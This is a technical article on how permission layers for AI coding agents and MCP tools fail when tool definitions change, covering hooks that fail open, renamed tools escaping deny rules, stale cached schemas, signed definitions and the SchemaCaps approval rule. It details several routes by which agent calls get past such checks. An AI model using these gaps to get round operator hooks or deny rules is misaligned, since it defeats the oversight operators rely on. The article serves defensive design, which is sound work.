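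The operator's Rego policy refuses this call. `endswith` needs a string, and by default OPA treats a type error in a built-in function as undefined, so `allow` stays false. The policy has failed closed, but it also refuses a list of Ana and another colleague, which the operator would want to allow. Somebody will complain, and somebody else will repair the rule, quite possibly like this:

```rego
some address in input.recipient
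endswith(address, "@example.com")
```

These two lines are true if at least one address on the list is in the operator's domain. Ana's address is, so the repaired policy lets Sam have the budget too. The author needed `every`, which requires all the addresses to pass.

Ordinary code can make the same mistake without any repair. Suppose the permission layer is a JavaScript wrapper that converts `recipient` to text before it tests the ending. JavaScript converts a list of strings by joining them with commas, so the text ends with the last address. If Ana is last, the wrapper approves the whole list. A wrapper that reads only the first item approves the whole list if Ana is first. In both cases the server shares the file with everyone on the list, although the permission layer has checked only one person.

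In Cedar, applying `like` to a list is an error, so Cedar skips the operator's `permit` and refuses the call. A looser policy might permit `share_file` in general and forbid recipients that match `*@rival.example`. That policy would block a call with Sam as the only recipient. But when Sam's address arrives in a list, the `forbid` produces the same type error, Cedar skips it, and the general `permit` allows the call, which discloses the file to Sam.

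Some type changes don't produce an error. If the storage company had changed `public` from a true/false value to a string, the agent would send `"true"` in quotation marks. Rego and Cedar both evaluate a comparison between a string and a true/false value as false, so the prohibition would stop matching and nothing would appear in the error log.

A deny rule on a parameter value also fails open when the tool's owner adds another way to write that value, because the rule blocks only the old spelling. Claude Code, for example, compares a parameter rule with the literal text that the model sends, so `Agent(model:opus)` matches the short name `opus` but not the full identifier of the same model.

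### A check that crashes or never replies

Many coding agents let the operator supply a hook, a program that the agent application runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook can block the call, so operators can use it to enforce permissions.

According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code checks the hook's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call. Code 0 means the hook ran properly, and the call proceeds unless the hook printed a refusal. With any other code and no valid decision in the output, the call proceeds by default and the user sees an error notice. That includes code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure.

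Interface changes make such failures more likely. For example, a hook written in Python might call `recipient.endswith("@example.com")`. After Change C, `recipient` may be a list, and Python lists have no `endswith`. The script stops with an exception and Python exits with code 1. The call still proceeds, because Claude Code treats the crash as a fault in the hook and not as a reason to stop the tool. A policy engine might have refused the same list, as OPA did above.

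The same default covers other failures:

- If the settings contain a mistyped path, the hook never starts and the call proceeds.
- If the hook reaches its time limit, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and lets the call continue.
- If the hook is a web service, it has to refuse by returning a success status with the refusal in the body. A service that responds with status 403, the usual code for a forbidden request, does not stop the call.

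A call that gets past a failed hook still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, so the user may see a permission prompt. The failure matters most when those rules already allow the tool and the hook was meant to catch exceptions.

Since Claude Code version 2.1.295, operators can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for hooks that are commands or web services. Claude Code then refuses the agent's tool call if the hook crashes, times out, has a missing script, or returns an HTTP error or unreadable output. The setting has no effect on commands that run in the background. Anthropic does not offer it for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server, and if that server is not connected, the agent's call goes ahead.

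Whether a failing hook blocks the tool call by default varies even within one product. A callback hook in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, blocks the call if it exceeds its time limit. On Windows computers without Git Bash, some failing hooks also block the call, but they stop doing so once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. An operator who tested such a hook before the installation would have seen it fail closed. An explicit `onFailure` setting removes this dependence on Git Bash.

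Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, does the opposite. Its API server can send each request to an admission webhook, a web service that accepts or rejects the request before it takes effect. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes the `failurePolicy` setting, which controls what happens when the webhook returns an unrecognised error or does not reply in time. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request. `Ignore` lets it continue, and a comment in one of the documentation's examples labels it "Fail-open". The API server waits 10 seconds for a reply unless the operator sets a different limit, from 1 to 30 seconds.

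Kubernetes also labels rejections in its counter by whether the webhook failed or refused the request, so an operator can see when a broken check is causing them. Claude Code's notice about a failed hook contains similar information, but by default it appears after the call has gone ahead.

The filters that decide whether a check applies can also fail. Operators can attach match conditions, short expressions that limit a check to certain requests. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* gives the evaluation order for policies that run inside the API server. If any condition is false, Kubernetes skips the policy, even if another condition produced an error. If none is false but one produced an error, `Fail` rejects the request and `Ignore` skips the policy. `Fail` therefore doesn't help when a condition runs without error but excludes requests that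 the policy should check.

### A rule tied to an old name

Permission layers usually select rules by the tool's name. Suppose the storage company renames `share_file` to `share_item`. If the operator has a list of permitted tools, the agent can no longer share files, but if the list is of prohibited tools and includes `share_file`, the agent can now share files despite the prohibition. Both outcomes have followed recent changes to coding agents and their tools.

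Early in 2026 the developers of Gemini CLI renamed its `search_file_content` tool to `grep_search`. They had prepared by adding aliases for old tool names, because users' security policies, written instructions to the model and saved "Always Allow" choices all refer to tools by name (SandyTao520, 2026, *feat(core): implement tool name aliasing for backward compatibility*). The aliasing change made the policy engine look for rules under a tool's old names as well as its current one.

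The alias system did not cover Gemini CLI's `excludeTools` setting, which removes tools from the model's reach. The code behind the setting compared only current names and left on every tool that the list did not name. If a user had excluded `search_file_content`, the tool therefore became available again under its new name, `grep_search`. *fix(core): expand excludeTools with legacy aliases for renamed tools* (SandyTao520, 2026) describes the fix, which adds the known aliases of each excluded name before the comparison. The developers merged it on 7 February, four days after the alias system. A file-search tool is fairly harmless to leave on by mistake, but the same code would have left on any renamed tool that a user had excluded under its old name.

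An automated review of the proposed alias system warned that calling the shell tool by an alias would bypass the special checks for shell commands, because the code applied them before fully resolving the name. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* now recommends `deny` rules in place of the old exclusion setting. The same page warns that policies in a project's own directory currently have no effect, so an exclusion moved there will not be enforced.

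GitLab, a software development platform, had the opposite problem because its permit-list failed closed after developers renamed tools. GitLab's stored agent definitions list the MCP tools that each agent may use, and the software keeps only the names that also appear on the current list of tools. *MCP server*, a GitLab bug report, names two renamed tools, including `gitlab_search`, which became `search`. The old names still worked in calls, but the current list contained only the new names, so agents saved before the renames lost those tools with no error or warning. Since the agents didn't have the tools, no call was refused, and nobody received the early warning that Saltzer and Schroeder expected from a refusal.

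The proposed fix converts the stored names to current ones before the comparison. GitLab's developers put it behind a switch so they could turn it off, because an agent could receive the wrong tool if the conversion picked the wrong name, according to GitLab's *[FF] mcp_tool_alias_resolution*. An alias on a permit-list transfers a permission to a tool that the person who granted the permission may never have seen.

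A third rename disabled hook scripts in Trellis, a workflow toolkit for coding agents. In version 2.1.63 of Claude Code, Anthropic renamed the internal tool that starts subagents from `Task` to `Agent`. Trellis's scripts stopped early unless the tool's name was `Task`, so after the update they stopped early every time, according to Trellis's release notes. These scripts added project guidelines to a subagent's context and did not guard anything, so only the quality of the work suffered. But security hooks often begin with the same test, to skip tools they don't cover. If such a hook ends normally without printing a decision, Claude Code does not count that as a failure, so even `onFailure` would not block the call. The Trellis developers had to change the scripts to accept both names and also add `Agent` to the settings that tell Claude Code when to run them.

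Claude Code warns at startup about a deny or ask rule whose tool name matches no known tool, but it exempts names that contain an underscore. Every MCP tool name contains underscores because Claude Code uses the form `mcp__server__tool`. If an MCP server's owner renames a tool, a deny rule for the old name no longer matches it, and Claude Code gives no warning. The name can also change without any action by the owner. If a user gets the same server through a plugin, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the tool's name, and hooks written for the plain server name never run.

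Adding a second tool for an existing capability has much the same effect as renaming a tool. Claude Code runs shell commands through its `Bash` tool, and many operators attach a hook to that name. Its `Monitor` tool can also start shell commands. Before version 2.1.314, a hook attached only to `Bash` did not run for those commands, so `Monitor` could start a command that the hook would have refused. Since that version, a `Bash` hook can refuse a `Monitor` command or have Claude Code ask the user, but its approval has no effect. Gemini CLI's aliases apply both old prohibitions and old permissions to the new name, which is reasonable for a pure rename but riskier if the tool itself also changes.

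Sometimes the application does not run the hook at all. According to a reply in *Unstable Cursor Hooks*, a thread on the user forum of the coding agent Cursor, there are known cases in which the pre-call hook does not run for particular tools, including the built-in web search. An operator cannot fix this from inside the hook and has to restrict those tools another way or do without them.

Kubernetes clients can sometimes reach the same kind of object through several versions of the API. For example, clients could once create a Deployment, which describes a running application, through both `extensions/v1beta1` and `apps/v1`. The `matchPolicy` setting decides whether a webhook registered to check requests for one version also receives requests made through another. If it is set to `Exact`, the webhook doesn't receive them, so a client can avoid the check by using the other version. Under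 the default setting, `Equivalent`, Kubernetes converts the request to the registered version and sends it to the webhook.

That protection ended when Kubernetes 1.16 removed Deployments from `extensions/v1beta1`, because Kubernetes does not treat a removed version as equivalent to the ones that remain. Since then, a webhook registered only for the old version has intercepted no Deployments, although clients still create them through `apps/v1`. Setting `failurePolicy` to `Fail` makes no difference, because the API server never calls the webhook, so no call can fail. To restore the check, the operator has to register the webhook for `apps/v1`. The Kubernetes documentation recommends registering for stable versions from the start.

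## Recording what was approved and noticing that it has changed

In most of these failures, the permission layer kept applying a rule to an interface that the rule's author never saw. To detect this, the layer needs a record of the approved interface and a recent copy of the tool's definition to compare with it.

### What an approval record holds

When a person approves `share_file`, the permission layer could save a record like this one, in which the hashes are made up and shortened:

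```json
{
  "server": "https://mcp.storage.example/mcp",
  "tool": "share_file",
  "schema_hash": "sha256:7d1e...",
  "description_hash": "sha256:c40a...",
  "server_version": "3.2.0",
  "policy_version": "2026-11-04",
  "approved_by": "j.ortiz@example.com",
  "expires": "2027-03-01"
}
```

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Server identity | A different server with a tool of the same name inherits the approval. |
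| Tool name | The approval covers every tool on the server, including later additions. |
| Schema hash | The owner adds `notify_url` and the approval still applies. |
| Description hash | The owner rewrites the text that guides the model, and nobody reviews it. |
| Version | The operator can't tell an upgrade from a return to an old release with a known flaw. |
| Policy version | Somebody deletes the rule against public links, and approvals that depended on it stay in force. |
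| Approver | One person's consent serves for everyone, and nobody knows whom to ask when the tool changes. |
| Expiry | The approval outlives the work it was for, and a change that no hash reveals never gets a review. |

The name a server reports is a poor identifier because two servers may report the same one. According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, clients should not rely on it to tell servers apart. Ameur and colleagues combine the reported name with a hash of the command that launches the server, which suits a server on the operator's own machine. For a remote server, the closest equivalent is the address the client connects to. An approval tied to that address lapses when the owner moves the server to another host, even if the move is routine.

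A server may also return different tools to different accounts, depending on what each credential permits. The layer should record which account it used to fetch the definition and use the same one when checking for changes. Otherwise it may treat a difference between accounts as a change in the tool.

Ameur and colleagues store the policy itself in the record, along with a hash of the client's list of authority-bearing arguments. If someone later relabels an approved argument as harmless, their system suspends the tool until a person reviews it.

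The layer should keep the full text of the approved definition as well as its hash. A hash shows only that something has changed, while the old text lets the layer check calls against the approved schema and show a reviewer the difference. The stored text must be the text the approver saw. If the application displays a cached definition and the layer hashes a newer one, the layer will record approval of a definition the approver never saw.

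An agent that can write files may be able to edit its own approvals, so the record needs protection too. Ameur and colleagues' prototype adds a signed receipt to a log at each decision and links each receipt by hash to the one before, so an operator can detect an altered or shortened log. The operator can't use the log to detect a server that shows different definitions to different clients, because each client has only its own history.

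### Hashing the definition

The order of the keys in a JSON object has no meaning, but it does affect the hash. `{"type": "string", "maxLength": 64}` and `{"maxLength": 64, "type": "string"}` are the same schema but have different hashes. A server that wrote its keys in a different order after a restart would void every approval.

The remedy is to put the definition into a standard form before hashing it. *MCP*, part of the documentation for ai-tool-guard, a small library for securing agent tools, describes a function that combines the tool's name with its schema, sorts the keys at every level and then computes a SHA-256 hash. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, has a similar recipe that server owners can run on their own tools. Developers choose which fields to include, and one version of the recipe includes the description.

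Sorting keys does not remove every meaningless difference. JSON lists keep their order, so reversing the two names in the `required` list of `share_file` changes the hash and triggers an unnecessary question, even though the schema's meaning is the same. A layer could sort that list too, but every extra rule risks hiding a real change by treating two different definitions as the same. For example, a rule that dropped all `null` values would hide the difference between a default of `null` and no default, which a policy may treat differently.

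The layer also shouldn't strip out keywords it doesn't recognise. MCP lets an owner add `x-mcp-header` to an argument's schema, which makes the client copy the argument's value into an HTTP header when it calls a remote server. If the storage company added it to `recipient`, the tool would accept the same calls, but every proxy along the way that can read the headers would see the recipient's address.

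The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 lets a tool's input schema use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, including alternatives, conditions and references to other definitions, though the schema must still describe an object, according to the release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, gives the example of a bank transfer that takes either two internal accounts or an IBAN and SWIFT code, but not a mixture. These schemas are no harder to hash, but it is harder to work out whether a new version accepts more inputs than the old one.

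When a reference points to another website, the hash covers the address but not the document there, so the owner can change the document without affecting the hash. The revision forbids software from fetching external references automatically. A strict layer can refuse any tool that has one, or the operator can deliberately fetch the document and keep a copy with the approval.

### Fetching the current definition

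The July revision removed session identifiers, so any running copy of a remote server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A permission layer that stored "approved for this session" under the protocol's identifier must now supply its own, such as one for the conversation.

The most direct way to notice a change is to request the tool list again just before a call. The client library described in Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses* has a `refresh` option that ignores any saved copy. The request requires a network round trip, but the layer itself adds little time. The prototype that Ameur and colleagues measured added 1.1 milliseconds per list, not counting the time needed to evaluate a changed schema.

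Even this leaves a gap, because the server can change between the list and the call. Without sessions, the two requests may also reach different copies of the server. If the storage company upgrades its copies one at a time, an old copy could supply the list and a new one could run the call.

The revision also puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading its body. The header has no schema version and includes only the arguments that the owner has marked for copying, if any. A gateway that relies on the name alone will treat `share_file` the same before and after any of the five changes.

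Clients can avoid repeatedly requesting the tool list by subscribing to change notices. The server's first message on the notice stream lists the kinds of notice it will send. The client should check that message, because a server that doesn't support tool notices will leave them out. When a notice arrives, the specification recommends that the client treat its saved list as stale, even if the list has not expired.

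The Python library described in Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* doesn't replay missed notices or reopen a dropped stream, so the client has to list the tools again whenever it reconnects. A careless or hostile owner may also send no notice at all. The layer can check sooner when it receives a notice, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the tool is unchanged.

### How long a stale list can stay in use

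The server gives a suggested lifetime for its tool list, in milliseconds, in a field called `ttlMs`. A second field, `cacheScope`, determines whether different users may share a saved copy. McCaffrey (2026) proposed these fields in *TTL for List Results*, arguing that many clients and servers have trouble keeping a notice stream open and need another way to stay current.

The lifetime starts when the client receives the list. If the server changes a tool immediately after sending it, the client may use the old definition for the whole lifetime. A gateway between them can keep its own copy and pass it on just before that copy expires. The client then starts a new lifetime, because the response has no field for how old the list already is. (HTTP has an `Age` header for this purpose.) With *n* caches in a row, the oldest definition that a call can rest on when the tool executes it is therefore

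*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ + *W*

where each *T* is the time that one cache keeps the list, and *W* is the time from the client's last reading of the list to the execution of the call.

Aklivity's *Listing Cache* describes a commercial gateway that keeps tool lists for five minutes by default. If the client also keeps them for five minutes, the list can be ten minutes old when the model reads it. If the call then waits 20 minutes for a person's approval, the tool definition can be half an hour old when the call runs. An example in Model Context Protocol's PHP documentation gives tool lists a lifetime of one hour and lets users share them, so a list kept by a shared proxy and then by a client could be two hours old before any wait for approval. Many servers will have no such delay, because the official Python and PHP libraries set the lifetime to zero by default.

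A gateway can also cause a client to miss a change after being notified of it. If the client requests the tool list again through a gateway that has not cleared its own cached copy, it gets the old list back with a new cache lifetime.

The formula has no fixed maximum. A client checks freshness only when it needs the list, so an application that loads its tools at the start of a long conversation may never check again. Model Context Protocol's caching rules also set no upper limit on `ttlMs` or on how long a client may keep an expired list while it cannot fetch a new one. McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could choose a very long lifetime but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore it, though the risk remains for clients that don't.

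A permission layer should therefore set its own maximum age for tool definitions. If it cannot get a definition younger than that, it has to hold or refuse the call. It also needs to fetch the definition directly from the server, since a cache may return an old list in a new response.

A stale list does limited harm if the layer checks every call against the approved schema, because the layer will refuse `notify_url` whether or not it has fetched the new definition. Arguments the agent leaves out are more dangerous, because their defaults can change. Suppose `public` had a declared default of false and the owner changed it to true. With the old list, the layer would treat a call without `public` as private and allow it, and the server would open the file to anyone with the link.

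### Signed definitions

Re-listing shows what the server offers now, but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which providers sign their definitions. The provider puts the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs all of it with a private key. The client verifies the signature with the matching public key and rejects the tool if this fails. It then looks for an earlier approval:

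- If there is none, the client asks the user to approve the tool.
- If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
- If the version is the same but the hash of the content is different, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
- If both match, the approval stands.
- If the version is older, it logs a warning, and a comment in the pseudocode leaves the choice between allowing, warning and blocking to policy.

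Finally, the client saves the tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions. The record doesn't include an approver or an expiry date, so an operator would have to add both.

The pseudocode's branch for older versions fails open because, after the warning, it saves the older version as approved without asking anyone. The signature on an old release stays valid, so an attacker who could make the server run an old release with a known flaw would pass the check. An implementer should block older versions or ask for approval before accepting them.

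Signatures work well against impostors, who can't sign as a trusted provider without its private key, but much less well against the provider itself. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool. Some weeks after users approve it, the provider changes the server code so that it also uploads their financial documents, and keeps the version number at 1.0. If the provider doesn't change the tool's definition, the hash and signature stay the same and ETDI raises no alarm.

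Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition could include a hash of the API description for the service behind the tool, so that changing the description would force a new version. But the provider supplies that hash too, and the wallpaper tool could start uploading documents without any change to its API. Change D, in which the server starts to treat an omitted `public` as true, would go undetected in the same way.

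ETDI also needs tool owners to cooperate. The July revision did not add signatures to tool definitions, so an operator can't expect an ordinary MCP server to provide them. An operator can store and compare hashes without any help from the owner.

### Checks at release time

An operator who installs a server as a package can compare tool definitions before putting a new release into use. An automated build starts the release in isolation, requests its tool list and compares the definitions' hashes with the approved ones. If any differ, the old release stays in service until somebody reviews the change. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* recommends comparing live schemas with pinned ones in a build like this or while the agent is running.

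For a local package, a build check is the only one of the four methods that catches a changed definition before any agent can use it. It can miss a server that changes its tool list while running, so the layer should keep comparing definitions after the build. For a remote service, a build check shows only what the server offered when the check ran, so the operator has to rely on re-listing the tools, with change notices to shorten the delay in detecting a change.

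### What eight MCP products do

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products as they stood on 30 September 2026: three families of software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building clients), four applications and one security scanner. They built a test server that widens its `read_file` tool mid-session by dropping the sandbox restriction and adding a `webhookUrl` argument. The server keeps the tool's name and description and sends a change notice. Each tested client then fetched the tool list again and called the tool with a value that only the new schema accepts.

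| Product and version | Evidence | Result when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK 1.31.0 | Run; source code read | Sends the widened call without comparing definitions |
| MCP Python SDK 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Run; source code read | Sends the widened call; only a handler that the developer supplies receives the notice |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | Run; source code read | Silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool changed |
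| VS Code 1.139.1, agent mode | Source code read | Approval survives, because it is tied to the tool's name |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation only | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation only | Could not be determined |
| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation only | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Run; source code read | No warning, because it hashes only the description |

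The evidence is weakest for the products that most people use. The researchers ran the three SDKs and the scanner, but none of the four applications. An SDK leaves approvals to the application built on it, so the application may still warn users when the SDK gives no warning. With such an SDK, though, developers get no check unless they write one or switch one on.

Vercel's optional check hashes each tool's description, input schema and title, according to the source code displayed by Socket, a software security company. This check also leaves the application to save the first set of hashes and decide what to do if they change. It doesn't hash annotations, so a tool could drop its read-only label without changing its hash.

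The result for mcp-scan is out of date because its developers removed the description check in version 0.4.6. Anthropic has released newer versions of Claude Code since the survey, but the changes to hooks in 2.1.295 and 2.1.314 do not make it compare tool definitions. A feature request on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, reports that Cursor's command-line agent ignores change notices and does not fetch the tool list again until the user restarts the session. This would delay the agent's use of a new argument, but it does not show whether Cursor asks for approval after the restart. An operator can find out by connecting the installed version to a test server that widens a tool in the same way.

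## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run terminal commands and work with files on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the schema for its `execute_command` tool allowed only two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. The release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, describe it as a convenience for Windows users who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt, and for Mac and Linux users with a preferred shell.

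The change is backward-compatible because every call that worked before still works, but it undermines any policy on `command`. Suppose an operator's policy for Command Prompt permits commands that start with `echo` and contain none of the characters `&`, `|`, `<` and `>`, which chain or redirect commands there. The policy permits `echo done; Remove-Item budget.xlsx`. This is harmless in Command Prompt, which prints everything after `echo`. In PowerShell, the semicolon starts a second command, which deletes the file. The policy's author had no reason to forbid semicolons before the change let the agent choose PowerShell.

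### Four rules for keeping or voiding an approval

When a permission layer detects that a tool's definition has changed, it needs a rule for deciding whether the old approval still applies. As before, [*S*] is the set of calls that the approved schema accepts, and [*S*′] is the set that the new schema accepts.

- **Pinning** voids the approval at any change. The layer can pin the whole definition or only the input schema.
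- **The compatibility rule** keeps the approval if every old call is still valid, or [*S*] ⊆ [*S*′].
- **The subset rule** keeps the approval if every call the new schema accepts was valid before, or [*S*′] ⊆ [*S*].
- **SchemaCaps**, the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, keeps the approval only if it can establish that no authority-bearing argument has gained an effective value.

The table applies them to the five changes to `share_file`. "Ask" means the layer requests a new approval, and "keep" means the old one remains valid.

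| Change | Pinning | Compatibility rule | Subset rule | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `notify_url` added | Ask | Keep | Ask | Ask |
| B: `visibility` replaces `public` | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| C: `recipient` may be a list | Ask | Keep | Ask | Ask |
| D: server treats an omitted `public` as true | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| E: `file_id` gets a maximum length | Ask | Ask | Keep | Keep |

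The compatibility rule misses A and C, which are the same kind of change as the new `shell` argument. It also requires approval for E, which lets the agent do nothing new. Pinning catches A, B and C but also stops E. No rule that compares definitions can catch D, or the similar change to DBHub that *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports.

SchemaCaps stops change B because `visibility` is a new argument on a closed object. Removing `public` would not have been enough to stop the change, because `public` was optional and had no declared default, so the agent could already leave the choice to the server.

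The subset rule and SchemaCaps agree on all five changes, but they differ on defaults. Suppose the schema declared that `public` defaults to false, and the storage company then deleted `public` from the schema. The new schema accepts only calls that the old one accepted, so the subset rule keeps the approval. But a call that omits `public` used to create a private share, and now the result depends on the server.

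### How SchemaCaps compares two schemas

SchemaCaps breaks a schema into coordinates. Each declared argument is a coordinate, including arguments nested inside other arguments. Each object also has one extra coordinate, which stands for all the fields that the schema does not list. For every coordinate, SchemaCaps compares the effective values that were possible before the change with those possible after it. (As before, ⊥ stands for "server decides".) For three of the changes to `share_file`, the comparison goes like this:

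- In A, the only effective value of `notify_url` was ⊥, because the closed object rejected the field. Now it is ⊥ or any string.
- In C, `recipient` could be any string. Now it can be any string or any list of strings.
- In E, `file_id` could be any string. Now it can be any string up to the maximum length, which is a smaller set.

The formal condition covers all the coordinates at once. Let *K* contain the authority-bearing arguments and every coordinate for unlisted fields. Let πₖ[*S*] be the set of combinations of effective values that the coordinates in *K* take across all calls *S* accepts. A change from *S* to *S*′ is non-amplifying if πₖ[*S*′] ⊆ πₖ[*S*], and amplifying otherwise.

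The definition refers to combinations because a schema can make one argument depend on another. Suppose a schema requires either `id` or `full_path`, and a new version requires neither. Each argument could already be omitted, so checking the arguments one at a time finds nothing new. But now a call can omit both, in which case the server picks the target.

Comparing combinations directly is hard, so SchemaCaps checks one coordinate at a time. Ameur and colleagues prove that this is enough if the coordinates in *K* vary independently in the old schema. SchemaCaps tests for independence by looking above those coordinates for keywords that tie arguments together, such as `anyOf`, `oneOf`, `if` and `not`. If it finds one, it requests an approval without attempting the comparison.

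That will happen more often as tool owners use the fuller JSON Schema vocabulary that the July revision of MCP allows. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, advises owners to move business rules from descriptions into schemas. The bank-transfer schema mentioned earlier, which separates internal from wire transfers, is Caldeira's example. It also requires a compliance code for amounts over 10,000. This schema blocks more bad calls than a plain one would, but every later edit to it, even one that narrows what it accepts, would need a person's approval, so SchemaCaps would do no more than pin the input schema.

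When a server publishes a new definition, the algorithm works through these steps in order:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the operator's own records now mark an approved argument as harmless when they did not before, suspend it.
3. If the tool has lost its read-only label, or gained one that marks it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend it.
4. If the input schema is the same as before, keep the approval. Edits to a description or title end here.
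5. If the old schema ties arguments together, or either schema contains a reference that the client can't resolve, suspend the tool.
6. Go through every coordinate that the operator has not marked as harmless. Suspend the tool if a closed object has a new argument, if an object has started to accept unlisted fields, or if an argument has become optional, has begun to accept `null` or has a different default. Do the same if an argument has disappeared that was required or had a default, or if a newly declared argument accepts values that the old schema did not allow in unlisted fields.
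7. For each of the same coordinates, run a schema checker to find out whether the old schema allowed every value that the new one allows. Suspend the tool on any result other than a clear yes.
8. If nothing has suspended the tool, bind the approval to the new schema and log the decision.

While a tool is suspended, the researchers' proxy hides it from the model, refuses any calls to it and gives a reason for the refusal. The person responsible can approve the new version, reject it or tighten the policy. If the owner later publishes a version that is non-amplifying compared with the approved schema, the suspension ends automatically.

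The coordinate for unlisted fields prevents a two-step way around the rule. A hostile owner could first make the object accept unlisted fields, which adds no named argument, and then declare `webhookUrl` in a later release. That declaration would allow no new value, because the object would already accept any field. SchemaCaps suspends the tool at the first release, when the object starts accepting unlisted fields.

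If a tool's object was open when somebody approved it, that approval already covers every possible field, so SchemaCaps would let the storage company add `notify_url` without a new approval. An operator should therefore look for open objects at the first approval.

### Why unlabelled arguments count as authority-bearing

The operator can keep a list that marks each argument as authority-bearing or harmless. SchemaCaps treats any argument missing from the list as authority-bearing, and if there is no list, it treats every argument that way. An operator who forgets to label a page-size limit will get an unnecessary approval request, but under the opposite default, forgetting to label a web address would let a change widen the tool's authority without a new approval. The labels never come from the server, so a server's owner gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

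Ameur and colleagues also tried a shortcut, a program that guesses the labels from field names. To test its accuracy, two of them labelled 176 arguments separately and a third settled the disagreements. A quarter of the arguments it flagged were not authority-bearing, and it missed at least 40% of the authority-bearing ones, including `saveScript` and `webhook.headers`. In a staged test it also missed an argument called `env`, which set the deployment environment.

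Labelling by hand can be difficult too. The two annotators agreed on 84% of the cases, and most of the rest were borderline identifiers that one of them marked "unsure". They had discarded an earlier round of labels because they had relied too much on an argument's structure to judge authority. An operator can start with no labels and mark an argument as harmless only after reading how the tool uses it. This leads to more approval requests at first but avoids relying on guesses.

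### What the researchers proved, tested and assumed

Ameur and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that safety carries over from one release to the next. If every silent step from *S*₀ to *S*ₙ is non-amplifying and the labels stay fixed, then the calls that the schema and policy together allow at *S*ₙ can't give the authority-bearing coordinates any value that wasn't already allowed at *S*₀. Many small updates therefore can't add up to a widening of authority if no single update widens it.

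The proof assumes that each step is non-amplifying. In practice, software makes that judgement, and the researchers tested this software but did not verify it. The treatment of effective values and unlisted fields also rests on written reasoning and tests. A further result, about what the server does, assumes that the server's effects never exceed what the arguments permit. Change D violates that assumption.

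The weakest component is the checker that compares two schemas. SchemaCaps uses the open-source library jsonsubschema, which can wrongly report that one schema fits inside another. For example, it may accept a change from "only false" to "true or false", which would let a flag like `public` widen unnoticed. In a test with 314 pairs of schemas where the first did not fit inside the second, the library wrongly accepted 37. Ameur and colleagues rewrote true/false fields into a form that the library handles correctly, which left 9 errors. They then added a random search for a value that the new schema accepts and the old one rejects, and that caught the remaining 9. A random search can miss such values, and they are easier to find in small test schemas than in large ones.

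*JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that deciding whether one schema includes another is EXPTIME-complete. A program can therefore always reach an answer, though in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the schemas. This contradicts Ameur and colleagues, who call the comparison undecidable in general. The paper also presents a more accurate checker than jsonsubschema. On 1,056 pairs of successive versions of public schemas, it answered correctly for 99.7%, with a median time of 4 milliseconds, compared with 83.8% for jsonsubschema. Most of jsonsubschema's failures were crashes or unsupported features. SchemaCaps treats these as "unknown" and requests an approval, so they take up people's time but do not let a widening through. The new checker handles JSON Schema only up to Draft 7, so a builder would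 have to translate the newer schemas that MCP allows.

The most instructive test of the whole rule used schemas small enough for a program to list every possible call and determine the exact answer. Of 600 generated changes, 330 were amplifying. The version of SchemaCaps submitted for peer review kept the approval for 27 of those. In 24 cases, the change deleted a required argument, or one with a default, from a closed object, as in the `public` example. In the other three, the old schema allowed unlisted fields of only one type, and the new schema declared a field of another type.

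Ameur and colleagues added the two missing checks, which are now part of step 6. The corrected rule missed none of the 330 changes and none of the 333 amplifying changes in a second set, where the old version had missed 33. Their audit of real releases could not have revealed the larger error, because the auditing program had the same error. The benchmark is also limited because the researchers devised the kinds of change it contains and discarded about a third of the valid changes, whose schemas allowed too many calls to list.

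The corrected rule was safe on this benchmark, but it required a new approval for 123 of the 270 changes that were not amplifying, largely because it does not compare schemas that tie arguments together. The compatibility rule missed 272 of the 330 amplifying changes.

### What each rule would have cost on real servers

To see how the rules work outside a benchmark, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested each release's tool list. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between successive releases. Of these, 580 were backward-compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened the tool.

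A widening could have more than one cause. The most common causes were a new argument on a closed object (167 changes), a broader set of values for an existing argument (134), and an object that began to accept unlisted fields (129). An argument became optional in 45 changes, and a declared default changed in only one.

Many of these widenings may be harmless. The program that guesses from field names flagged 84 of the 580 compatible changes as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument. Human reviewers confirmed 66 of these and found 10 others that the program had missed, so the true number is at least 76.

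The table shows how many new approvals each rule would have required for existing tools. Every rule would also have required a new approval for each of the 907 tools that owners added.

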